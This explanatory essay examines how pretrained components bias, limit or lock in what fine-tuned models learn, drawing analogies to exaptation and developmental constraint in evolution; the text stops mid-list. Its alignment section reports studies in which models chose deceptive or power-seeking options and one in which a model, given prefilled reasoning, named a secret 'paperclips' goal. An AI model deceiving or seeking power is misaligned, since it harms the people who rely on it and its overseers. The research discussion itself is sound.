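# How inherited pretrained components constrain what fine-tuned systems learn

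## What a fine-tuned model inherits from pretraining

Most AI systems start from a neural network already trained for something else. The first, long stage of training, on broad data, is called pretraining. Further training on a narrower task or dataset is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned system therefore contains much structure that its final task did not shape. That structure might only favour some solutions, or it might rule some out or determine how the finished system works. Which of these it does matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers do most alignment training after pretraining.

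*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about pictures, built from two separately trained networks. The first is an image encoder of about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), taken from the model Kimi K2.6, which turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. The second is GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters that could previously take in only text. A projector, a small network of 50 million parameters, connects the two by converting the encoder's lists into the form in which GLM-5.2 receives words. Training changed only the projector. The encoder and the language model were frozen, meaning that training left them unchanged. The team started with the projector that had connected the encoder to Kimi and refitted its last layer to GLM-5.2's vocabulary.

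The assembled system partly works. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level questions that come with images, it scores 56.8%, compared with 42.3% without the images and about 12% for random guessing. On tasks that require comparing several images, it scores 39.6%, barely above the 37.8% it reaches with no images. This small gain may be due to the training data rather than the frozen parts, because the team trained the projector only on single images.

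Other developers freeze less. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, and its training recipe became a standard one. They first trained only the connecting layer, on 595,000 image-text pairs, then trained that layer and the language model together, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still follows this recipe. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), kept the image encoder and language model frozen only for a warm-up of 67 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained everything on about two trillion more. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models with frozen encoders, except for one 12-billion-parameter model that has no encoder and takes in raw image patches. Training on images and text together from early on avoids the biases of a separately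 pretrained encoder, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out, but it needs far more image data and can destabilise the language model.

According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), earlier comparisons between freezing pretrained components and training them further gave mixed results. In its own experiment, on a model that turns text and images into vectors for search, continuing to train the already strong Gemma 4 encoder instead of freezing it greatly improved results.

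### Weights, representations and mechanisms

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that the arithmetic uses. They make up nearly all of its parameters. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples; the training program computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

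$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of trainable weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Freezing a component means leaving its weights out of $\theta$. A frozen component still affects what the other parts learn, because the slope for any weight depends on everything between that weight and the final answer. In the picture assistant, every correction to the projector passes back through GLM-5.2's frozen layers.

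Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, because nothing in the formula resets them when a new stage begins. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the new data equally well, so the starting point can affect which setting training reaches as well as how quickly it gets there.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input, and a feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes and later layers can use. Lee and colleagues looked for such features in their assistant by training a simple linear classifier on the projector's output, patch by patch, to tell object from background in photographs, such as a dog from the grass around it. The classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language model's 78 layers together added at most 0.03. The image data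 therefore already contained the distinction when it reached the language model, GLM-5.2, whose role was closer to translation.

A model's mechanism is the set of features and internal computation that produces its output. A model can answer an MMMU-Pro question correctly by using the picture or by combining the question's wording with general knowledge, as the 42.3% score without images shows. On accounting questions from the original MMMU test, adding the image raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, while accuracy on art questions was 63.3% without the image and 56.7% with it (these are small samples, a few dozen questions per subject). So a model may answer a question about a painting correctly without using the painting, and the score alone isn't enough to tell. The mechanism starts to matter when someone asks a question whose wording doesn't hint at the answer.

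### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a document. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this simple task teaches the model so much. Predicting the next line of a worked multiplication takes some grasp of multiplication, and predicting a story takes a model of what its characters want. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant.

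Midtraining follows pretraining and continues document-style training on selected data, often with more code and mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly came from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. The boundary between midtraining and later stages is also unclear, because developers now include example instructions and reasoning in midtraining data.

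Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to users' requests. Reinforcement learning then works on responses that the model generates itself. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

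$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Two details of the recipe bear on inheritance. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model that entered the stage, which deliberately holds the result near its starting point. And the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer, so the scores depend on pretrained features as well.

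Many recipes now replace or supplement the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Olmo 3, a language model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published every stage, uses such checks after supervised fine-tuning and a round of training directly on preferred and rejected responses. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the timetable for the 32-billion-parameter version:

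| Stage | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44.5 days |
| Midtraining | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens | about 1.5 days |
| Extension to long documents | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Post-training | example responses, preference pairs, checkable tasks | about 9 days |

A little well-aimed training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even though pretraining takes most of the data and computation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this imbalance may make tendencies acquired early hard to overwrite. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their projector on examples that left the space for reasoning empty, the assembled systems largely stopped reasoning before they answered. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, only 19% of responses on MMMU-Pro contained any reasoning, even with the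 reasoning mode switched on. A short run of reinforcement learning brought the reasoning back. The language model's weights did not change in either round of training, so it still had the ability to reason when the behaviour had mostly disappeared.

### Bias, limit and lock-in

"Constraint" can mean several things here, and evidence for a weak constraint often gets used to support a strong one.

A bias inherited from pretraining makes some solutions less likely to be learned. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bias exactly for a very simple kind of network. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training arrives at the one with the lowest total penalty, and inputs that the network relied on in pretraining can carry a lower penalty than the rest. The paper also identifies starting conditions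 under which pretraining does not affect which solution is learned. Biases can also disappear in practice. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an image encoder that started from random weights matched a pretrained one on questions about images once both had the same joint training with a language model.

A limit makes a solution impossible to learn. If a frozen image encoder gives two different photographs exactly the same output, training later components cannot make the system answer differently about them. The limit lasts while the encoder is frozen, but unfreezing the encoder may reduce the limit to a bias or remove it.

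Lock-in means that the system retains a particular mechanism no matter how it is later trained. For example, a pretrained classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them. Fine-tuning on farm photographs could raise its accuracy to 100% while it still relies entirely on its grass detector. This would be retention, but it would be lock-in only if no further training, even on thousands of photographs of cows on beaches, could make the classifier stop relying on that detector.

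Bias, limits and lock-in require different evidence. A bias shows up as a difference in how often or how quickly training reaches a solution from different starting points. A limit can sometimes be deduced from the architecture, as with the two photographs. Lock-in is a claim about every possible later training, but an experimenter can only try some, so a mechanism that survives every kind of fine-tuning tested may still change under another.

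### The argument against aligning a model only after pretraining

These distinctions matter most for an argument about alignment, which runs as follows.

1. Pretraining forms structure that bears on a model's values and conduct.
2. Later training reuses this structure instead of replacing it.
3. The reused structure governs behaviour in situations that the later training did not cover.
4. Post-training cannot reliably alter the structure.

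If all of this is true, alignment applied only after pretraining is unreliable. The model will behave as intended in the kinds of situations its post-training included, but elsewhere its behavior will depend on what it learned in pretraining. That behavior need not be bad, but the developers will not have ensured that it is good.

Tice and colleagues tested fairly directly whether pretraining shapes a model's conduct. They use the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when the prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training documents about AI. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for a model whose training data included roughly 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved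 AIs. Each scenario was a single question with two possible answers, which is very different from the work of an AI agent.

As evidence of reuse, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic cite tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features. Researchers who fit such a tool to a base model can usually apply it to the post-trained version as well, which suggests that the features still stand for similar things. They caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find them more often than new ones. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions, finds a change in how models read out what they represent. That fits the premise of reuse, but it also exposes a gap in the argument, which requires models to keep dispositions and not only concepts. A model can,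 for example, reuse the concept of deception to avoid deceiving anyone.

A model's behaviour outside the range of its post-training is harder to determine. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to a mention of a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories and essays. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, so it almost certainly came from pretraining. But the prewritten text more or less required the model to name a secret goal, so the test is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. In a less contrived test, Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training, with safety examples mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, and then tested for deception and power-seeking. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless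 behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on stories of good AIs.

Post-training might be able to close that gap if it were aimed at doing so, which this post-training was not. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work by Ji and colleagues on "elasticity", a reported tendency of aligned models to return towards their pretrained behaviour under further training. One of their own results counts against this, because a model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs was better behaved after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the post-training at leading companies.

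The word "reliably" also makes the last premise weaker than a claim of lock-in. The premise would be true even if pretraining left only a strong bias, provided the inherited behaviour kept coming back under ordinary further training or in unfamiliar situations. Refuting it would require showing that a post-training method changes conduct well beyond its own examples and that the change lasts.

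## Exaptation and developmental constraint, and how far they apply to neural networks

Evolutionary biologists have long argued about how much an organism's inherited structure restricts what natural selection can make of it. Two of their ideas correspond to premises of the argument against aligning a model only after pretraining. An exaptation is a feature that is useful in a role it did not originally evolve for. Later training is similarly supposed to reuse structure from pretraining. A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the variants that can arise, caused by how an organism develops. Pretraining would have a similar effect if it restricted what fine-tuning can produce.

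### Adaptation, exaptation and co-option

Gould and Vrba coined the word in *Exaptation* (1982) because biologists used "adaptation" in two senses. It could mean a feature that natural selection built for its present role, or any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce today, whatever its origin. Darwin had noticed that a feature can be useful in a role it wasn't selected for. A newborn mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps its head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, also have unfused skulls. Darwin concluded that the gaps between the bones came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

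Gould and Vrba used "adaptation" only for features that natural selection built for their current role. They called other useful features "exaptations," and they called the recruitment of a feature into a new role "co-option."

| Where the feature came from | What it does now | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present role | The same role | Adaptation |
| Selection shaped it for a different role | A new role | Exaptation |
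| It arose without selection for any role, for example as a by-product of growth | A new role | Exaptation |

Gould and Vrba thought biologists had neglected co-opted by-products in particular. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female organs had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed that high levels of male hormones, which may also make the females large and dominant, produced the organs as a side effect, and that the greeting came later. Measurements from 1979 fit this account. Female spotted hyenas had as much male hormone in their blood as males did, while females of two related species, which lack the male-like organs, had much less. But Gould and Vrba admit that the order could be reversed, with selection for the greeting raising the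 hormone levels.

Their best-known example is the feather. In a common account of bird evolution, which they use without vouching for it, feathers first evolved as insulation. Feathers then became useful for catching insects, and selection enlarged the ones on the arms, which made the arms better traps. These larger feathers were also useful for flight, and selection then reshaped feathers, skeleton and nerves for flying. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. Its wings do not seem to differ from those of close relatives that hunt in other ways, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The heron's posture is an adaptation, because it appears to be inherited behaviour that evolved for fishing.

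Changes that refine a feature after it has been co-opted for a new use count as adaptations. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the feather's basic design is an exaptation for flight, and the later changes that made it better for flying are secondary adaptations. They expected most complex features to combine the two.

In the feather story, Gould and Vrba also say that development constrained which body coverings could evolve later, because early changes in an embryo's cells lead either to hair or to feathers. As far as they knew, no descendant of the first feathered species evolved fur. That is weak evidence of a strict limit, since fur may have been possible but unlikely, or birds may have had little to gain from it.

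### Is exaptation a separate category?

Larson, Stephens and colleagues argue in *Exapting Exaptation* that biologists cannot separate exaptation from adaptation. Most traits serve several purposes at once, and the balance among them shifts gradually, so there may be no point when a trait switches roles. Every trait is also a modified version of something older that did a different job. If every adaptation is an exaptation when traced back far enough, the term doesn't distinguish one kind of trait from another. Larson and colleagues would keep it for cases where someone deliberately gives a thing a new function, as when carnival musicians in Trinidad turned oil containers into steel drums.

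Gould and Vrba had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that histories are hard to reconstruct, but said that the right fossil could settle a particular case. For example, a small running dinosaur with feathers, ancestral to birds, would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Since the 1990s palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. The objection works well against calling a trait an exaptation without saying for what, but much less well against the claim that feathers existed before flight, which specifies a feature, a role and an order of events.

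This kind of history is easier to establish for a neural network, because developers can save the weights at any point in training. An engineer who builds an old image encoder into a new system also meets Larson and colleagues' stricter requirement of deliberate reuse. But the engineer chooses only the encoder, and which of its internal features the finished system relies on depends on how training goes. The reuse of those features is therefore closer to the biological case than to the steel drum.

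### Developmental constraint and the missing baseline

The standard definition of developmental constraint, given by John Maynard Smith and colleagues in 1985, is "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" that results from the structure or dynamics of the developmental system (quoted in Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024, *The logic of monsters*). An organism's phenotype is its observable form and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Some later authors exclude biases and use "constraint" only when a variant is impossible.

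Pere Alberch, who co-wrote the 1985 paper, looked for constraints in deformed animals. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally occur, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. He assumed that such animals die without leaving offspring, so natural selection could not have gradually refined them, and he attributed the pattern to how heads develop. Cao and colleagues reply that selection also acts inside the embryo. Some forms may begin to develop but die before anyone can see them, so the absence of a form does not show that development cannot produce it.

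Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, raises a more basic objection. A bias is a departure from some expectation, and the literature seems to expect that, without interference from development, bodies would vary in every direction with equal ease. He argues that no developmental process could produce such variation. In one of his simulations, a flat sheet of cells folds because cells along one edge release a chemical signal and the cells that receive it contract. Mutations that strengthen or weaken these interactions can change how sharply the sheet curves, or how gradually the curve flattens out away from the edge. They cannot make the sheet curve more steeply further from the edge, which would take a substantially different network of interactions. Without any interactions, the sheet would stay flat. He concludes that it makes little sense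 to describe development as holding back variation that would otherwise have appeared.

Salazar-Ciudad's view changes how one interprets experiments. Researchers bred butterflies for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one on the forewing, and for the reverse. Both attempts worked, and the researchers took this to mean that no developmental constraint was present. Salazar-Ciudad points out that the new eyespots arose through changes in development, so development helps explain the success as much as it would have helped explain a failure.

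One reply is that critics of "constraint" take the word too negatively. Brigandt's *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* treats constraint and evolvability (the ability to generate viable, heritable variation) as two aspects of one phenomenon, because explaining which variants arise easily also explains which do not. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* adds that neither Alberch nor the 1985 definition treated constraints as mere restrictions. These arguments defend the concept's usefulness but do not settle the question of the baseline.

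Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, avoid the problem by using "bias" to mean that random mutations produce some forms more often than others. An equal chance for every form is then only a baseline for measuring bias, and nobody has to believe that a real organism could vary so evenly. They also cite simulations in which a strong enough bias led populations to settle on less fit forms although fitter ones were available, so a bias can decide the outcome without making any alternative impossible.

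For networks, researchers can create the missing baseline by training the same architecture on the same fine-tuning data from random weights, or from a different pretrained model. Comparing the results shows whether pretraining made a solution more or less likely relative to that starting point. The baseline does not have to be neutral, and even random weights are not, since Dingle and colleagues list deep neural networks among the systems that favour simple outputs.

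### How correlated traits bias evolution

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that many genes influence, offers an equation for this kind of bias. Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2003), in *Stability of the G-Matrix in a Population Experiencing Pleiotropic Mutation, Stabilizing Selection*, give it as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

In the multivariate breeder's equation, $\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$, $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in a population's average traits over one generation. The selection gradient $\beta$ gives the direction and strength of selection on each trait. The matrix $G$ describes the population's genetic variation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each trait, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of traits. The covariance is high when the genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

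Suppose that the traits are arm length and leg length, with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If selection favours longer arms and longer legs equally, $\beta = (1, 1)$. Each trait changes by $1 + 0.9$, so the response is $(1.9, 1.9)$. If selection favours longer arms and shorter legs, $\beta = (1, -1)$, and the response is only $(0.1, -0.1)$. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the population changes 19 times as much in the first. If selection favours longer arms and ignores leg length, $\beta = (1, 0)$ and the response is $(1, 0.9)$, so legs lengthen almost as much as arms for no benefit.

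Selection can undo this bias over enough generations. Suppose the best possible body has arms two units longer than now and legs the same length, and that in each generation $\beta$ is a tenth of the remaining distance to that target. After ten generations the arms are 0.97 units longer and the legs 0.78 units longer. After 300 generations the arms are 1.95 units longer, and the legs have returned to within 0.05 units of their original length.

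The detour is harmless only if there is one best body plan and the population has enough time to reach it. If several body plans would work well, the population tends to evolve towards the one closest to its direction of greatest genetic variation, and may then stay there.

A correlation of exactly 1 turns the bias into a limit. Every entry in $G$ is then 1, so selection along $(1, -1)$, however strong, produces a response of $(0, 0)$. With a correlation of 0.999, the response would be $(0.001, -0.001)$, which would be hard to tell from zero in an experiment of ordinary length.

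Even this limit holds only while $G$ stays the same. Jones and colleagues simulated two traits influenced by 50 genes over thousands of generations. $G$ was most stable when mutations tended to push both traits in the same direction, when selection favoured particular combinations of the traits, and when the population was large. In real organisms, $G$ is often similar across populations of one species but differs more obviously between species. Gradient descent has a corresponding equation, in which a network's existing features determine which changes to its output are easy to make.

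### Evidence from sticklebacks and other vertebrates

*Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* (Schluter, 1996) tested whether genetic correlations still affect evolution over long periods. Schluter crossed wild threespine sticklebacks (small fish) from a lake on Vancouver Island and compared parents with offspring in 67 families. He measured five traits, including mouth width and the number of gill rakers, the bristles that help a fish retain its food. One combination of traits accounted for 71% of the genetic variation. It ranged from short, slender fish with narrow mouths and many, long rakers to longer, deeper-bodied fish with wide mouths and few, short rakers.

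The main direction in which other stickleback populations in the region differed from one another was close to the direction of greatest genetic variation. The angle between the two was 18°, compared with about 68° for directions chosen at random.

Schluter then used published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice. The average angle across all five groups was about 35°. Species that diverged close to the direction of greatest variation also diverged further, and he found no large change in a markedly different direction. The two flycatcher species differed in such a direction, but only slightly. The most distant pair, two species of mice, had been separate for roughly four million years. The bias looked weaker for older pairs, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the data do not show how long the bias takes to fade.

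This is good evidence that genetic variation predicts the direction of evolution, but weaker evidence that it causes it. Schluter gives two alternative explanations. Selection could have shaped both the variation within a population and the later differences between species, so that they match without either constraining the other. For example, a lake may contain plankton in open water and other prey on the bottom, each best caught by a different kind of fish. Interbreeding between species could also produce a match. Schluter thought this less likely, partly because the sparrow species he used does not currently hybridise, but he could not rule out the selection explanation.

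Fine-tuning experiments face the same difficulty. A classifier that recognises cows by the surrounding grass may have inherited this shortcut from pretraining, or it may have learned it from the farm photographs used in fine-tuning, which also show cows on grass. If a network with no pretraining learns the same shortcut from those photographs, inheritance is not needed to explain it.

### Learning to read with an older visual system

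People have been writing for only about five thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a brain region for reading. Yet according to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, a region of the visual cortex responds to written words in all good readers, at or near the same place whatever writing system they use. A patient with epilepsy lost the ability to read when surgeons removed this region.

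Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain how people learn to read with the neuronal recycling hypothesis. As *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes it, reading takes over circuits that already perform related computations, and competes with older functions such as recognising faces or objects. This would be co-option within one lifetime, and the older organisation of the visual system would help determine where in the brain reading is processed.

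The details of the original hypothesis have not held up. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school. The part of the cortex that came to respond to words had not previously specialised in faces. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* recounts that it had responded only weakly to any category, with a mild preference for tools in some parts. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to propose that reading takes up weakly specialised tissue and then prevents the left hemisphere's face areas from expanding into it. A second study that followed children over time traced word areas partly to tissue with a weak preference for limbs, a preference that declined as the children grew.

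Ten children is a small sample, but neither study suggests that reading displaced a strongly specialised area. Reading seems to inherit a general ability to distinguish shapes from tissue that had not yet specialised in a particular kind of object.

Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, set up a version of this in an artificial network. They first trained it to recognise 1,000 categories of pictures. Some copies then continued training on the same pictures plus 1,000 written words, while control copies continued for equally long on pictures alone. In the layer just before the output, the controls had about four units on average that responded selectively to a script, compared with 40 to 100 in the networks that learned to read. Accuracy on pictures fell only from 36.8% to 36.4%, and the French-reading networks identified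 88% of test words.

The experiment shows that an image network can learn to read while still performing its old task. It does not reproduce the competition proposed in the original hypothesis, perhaps because the pictures stayed in the training data.

### When a network mechanism is an exaptation

To call a mechanism in a network, such as a learned feature, an exaptation, researchers need to show that it had an earlier role, that later training retained its structure, and that the finished system uses it for something new. They can test for an earlier role using the saved pretrained weights, for example by switching the feature off and checking whether the network gets worse at its original task. To test for retention, they can compare what the feature responds to before and after fine-tuning and measure how much its weights have changed. They can then switch the feature off in the finished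 system to check that the new task depends on it, since a representation may contain many features that nothing downstream uses.

A frozen encoder passes the retention test automatically, since its weights cannot change. LLaVA's encoder came from CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and has a new role helping a language model answer questions. The encoder that Lee and colleagues moved from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2 is a less clear example. It already supplied one language model with information about pictures and now does the same for another, so "transplant" describes it better than "exaptation".

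Calling an individual feature inside a frozen encoder an exaptation requires separate evidence that the new system uses it. Lee and colleagues found that their projector's output distinguished object from background. GLM-5.2 could have used this distinction, but any particular answer may not have depended on it. Gould and Vrba use the term "preaptation", or "potential exaptation", for a feature that could serve a new role but does not yet do so.

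A circuit that fine-tuning has modified is harder to classify. In Agrawal and Dehaene's networks, the comparison with the controls shows that training on words produced the word-selective units, but we cannot tell from the number of units alone what each one responded to before. If a unit already detected curved edges and now uses that ability to recognise the letter "o", it would be an exaptation, and any small adjustments that made it better at reading would be secondary adaptations. If training had instead rewritten nearly all of its incoming weights, the existing unit would have a new mechanism.

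Biology has similar mixed cases. Lysozyme is an enzyme that kills bacteria by breaking down their cell walls. In mammals, a duplicate of its gene evolved to produce a milk protein that doesn't work as an enzyme by itself but helps another protein make milk sugar. Gould and Vrba call lysozyme an exaptation with respect to milk production, and the altered protein an adaptation for it. A modified circuit may also need both terms, so it is useful to report which parts fine-tuning kept and which it changed. Experiments on mechanisms that survive fine-tuning try to do this.

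A network trained from scratch does not meet exaptation's requirement of an earlier role, because its weights start out random and have never served another objective. Its mechanisms could still resemble co-opted by-products if some random pattern of weights happened to be useful and training built on it. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes training in roughly these terms, as selection from a large initial pool of random patterns. A feature could also form early in training for one part of the task and later become useful for another, which would meet the definition of exaptation within a single training run. But we can learn little from such cases about inheritance from pretraining, and networks trained from scratch are most useful as controls in studying it.

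### Where the analogy breaks down

Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and selection acts on whatever variants appear. Gould and Vrba write that exaptations "originate randomly with respect to their effects". Gradient descent, by contrast, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so a pretrained feature that is slightly useful for a new task can start to improve at once, while many other weights change with it. A change that would require many lucky mutations in evolution may therefore be routine for a network, and its absence in nature is poor evidence that training could not produce it.

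But gradients are limited too, because they give the direction of improvement only near the network's current weights. Training can therefore settle on one solution when a better but very different one exists. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, since it can only reinforce responses that the model happens to generate.

Erden sees a further difference that suggests inherited structure may be more fragile in networks than in organisms. Evolution keeps generating new variation on top of existing structure, while gradient descent, in his account, only refines the variation present at the start. Training on a new task can also alter the whole network and damage what it had learned, whereas organisms can often reuse a developmental programme while keeping the original. In one experiment on fruit flies, for example, changing the regulation of eye development produced fairly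 complete eye-like structures on the wings.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, therefore propose networks with a similar kind of regulation. They regard replaying old examples during new training as a workaround that becomes impractical over a long lifetime of learning. In Agrawal and Dehaene's experiment, keeping the old pictures in the training data preserved almost all of the network's accuracy on them, but the experiment added only one new task.

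Evolution can also change development only in ways that let embryos survive. Early in a vertebrate's development, a rod of tissue called the notochord sends a signal that organises the nervous system. Cao and colleagues explain that if this signalling is too disrupted, the embryo dies, probably in any environment. Steps that a lot of later development depends on are therefore hard for evolution to change. The later layers of a neural network similarly depend on the early ones, but a developer can change the early layers, accept that the network will perform terribly for a while, and train the later layers to match.

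Engineers can also replace a part or move it to another model, as Lee and colleagues did, while no bird can exchange its feathers for a mammal's fur. So the hair and feather split, even if it is permanent in birds, gives little reason to expect lock-in in a network whose developers can change any weight. The comparison with evolution supports bias better than lock-in, because the breeder's equation shows that a system can respond strongly in one direction and weakly in another even when every direction remains open.

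Replacing a part requires knowing where it is. An image encoder has its own set of weights, but a tendency to deceive might be spread across much of a language model and mixed up with abilities that the developers want to keep. They could retrain every weight involved and still not know whether they had removed the tendency or only made it less visible.

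## How pretrained features make some solutions easier to learn than others

Fine-tuning data are often consistent with several solutions, as with the farm photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. This bias depends on the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights, and pretraining influences it by setting the starting weights.

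### Lazy and rich learning

A network can fit new data while its features stay almost fixed, by changing only how much each feature contributes to the output. Researchers call this lazy learning. In rich learning, also called feature learning, the features themselves change. Lazy learning can happen even when every weight is free to change. In a very wide network, for example, tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output, so the network can fit the data while its features hardly change.

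For lazy learning, a short equation describes the whole course of training. A small change to the weights changes the output on each example by roughly the slope of that output with respect to each weight, multiplied by the change in the weight. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) substitutes the gradient descent step into this approximation, which gives the change in the outputs directly. With squared loss (half the sum of the squared errors), one step is

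$$\Delta f = -\eta K (f - y)$$

Here $f$ lists the network's outputs on the training examples, $y$ lists the correct answers, so $f - y$ is the error, and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

which is large when the same weights affect the output on both examples, so that correcting one also moves the other. In lazy learning $K$ keeps the value that the initial weights give it. Anyone with the pretrained network could therefore work out in advance which errors fine-tuning will correct quickly.

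Take two examples with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a step size of 0.1. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the error shrinks by 19% per step and is below 1% of its original size after 22 steps. If one output is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the error shrinks by 1% per step, and getting below 1% takes 459 steps. The network quickly learns what the two examples have in common and is very slow to learn to tell them apart.

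These numbers are the same as those in the $G$ matrix for arm and leg length, and the breeder's equation $\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$ has the same form. *Fruit of Preterition*, a set of personal notes on learning theory, makes the correspondence exact by writing $G = JMJ^\top$, where $M$ describes how mutation varies the genes and $J$ describes how the traits respond to each gene. If mutation varies all genes equally and independently, $G$ becomes $JJ^\top$, which is the formula for $K$ with genes in place of weights. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, draws a similar parallel from evolutionary theory, treating the population's covariance matrix as a rule for rescaling each step. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, also matches genes to trainable weights, but matches traits to the activity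 of a network's units.

The parallel between $G$ and $K$ is limited to the equations for a single step. $G$ summarises differences among the members of a population, while $K$ describes how one network would respond to small changes in its weights. Similar equations for one step don't guarantee similar behaviour over many steps, because both matrices can change. In rich learning, $K$ changes during training because the slopes that make it up depend on the weights, so an error that was slow to correct at the start can become fast to correct.

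### Inheritance in a diagonal linear network

We cannot use the kernel equation to predict which solution rich learning reaches, because $K$ changes during training. Anguita and colleagues get exact answers by studying a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to solve. Their theory builds on a special case that Lippl and Lindsey worked out in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023).

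In a diagonal linear network, every input represents a feature and has its own path to the output. The network multiplies input $d$ by a first-layer weight $w_d$ and then by an output weight $v_d$, and adds up the results, so the input's coefficient is $\beta_d = w_d v_d$. (Each path also has a twin that is subtracted, so that coefficients can be negative.) The network can only compute a weighted sum, but its training is more complicated because each weight on a path changes at a speed proportional to the other.

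Training goes through these steps:

1. Pretraining fits a first task perfectly and produces coefficients $\beta_{PT}$. If the initial weights were very small and equal in the two layers, both weights on a path end up with size $\sqrt{|\beta_{PT,d}|}$, so the inputs that pretraining relied on have large first-layer weights.
2. The experimenter resets all output weights to one value, $\gamma$, and makes each path equal to its twin, so that the network's output is zero again. The first-layer weights stay.
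3. Fine-tuning trains both layers until they fit a second task perfectly.

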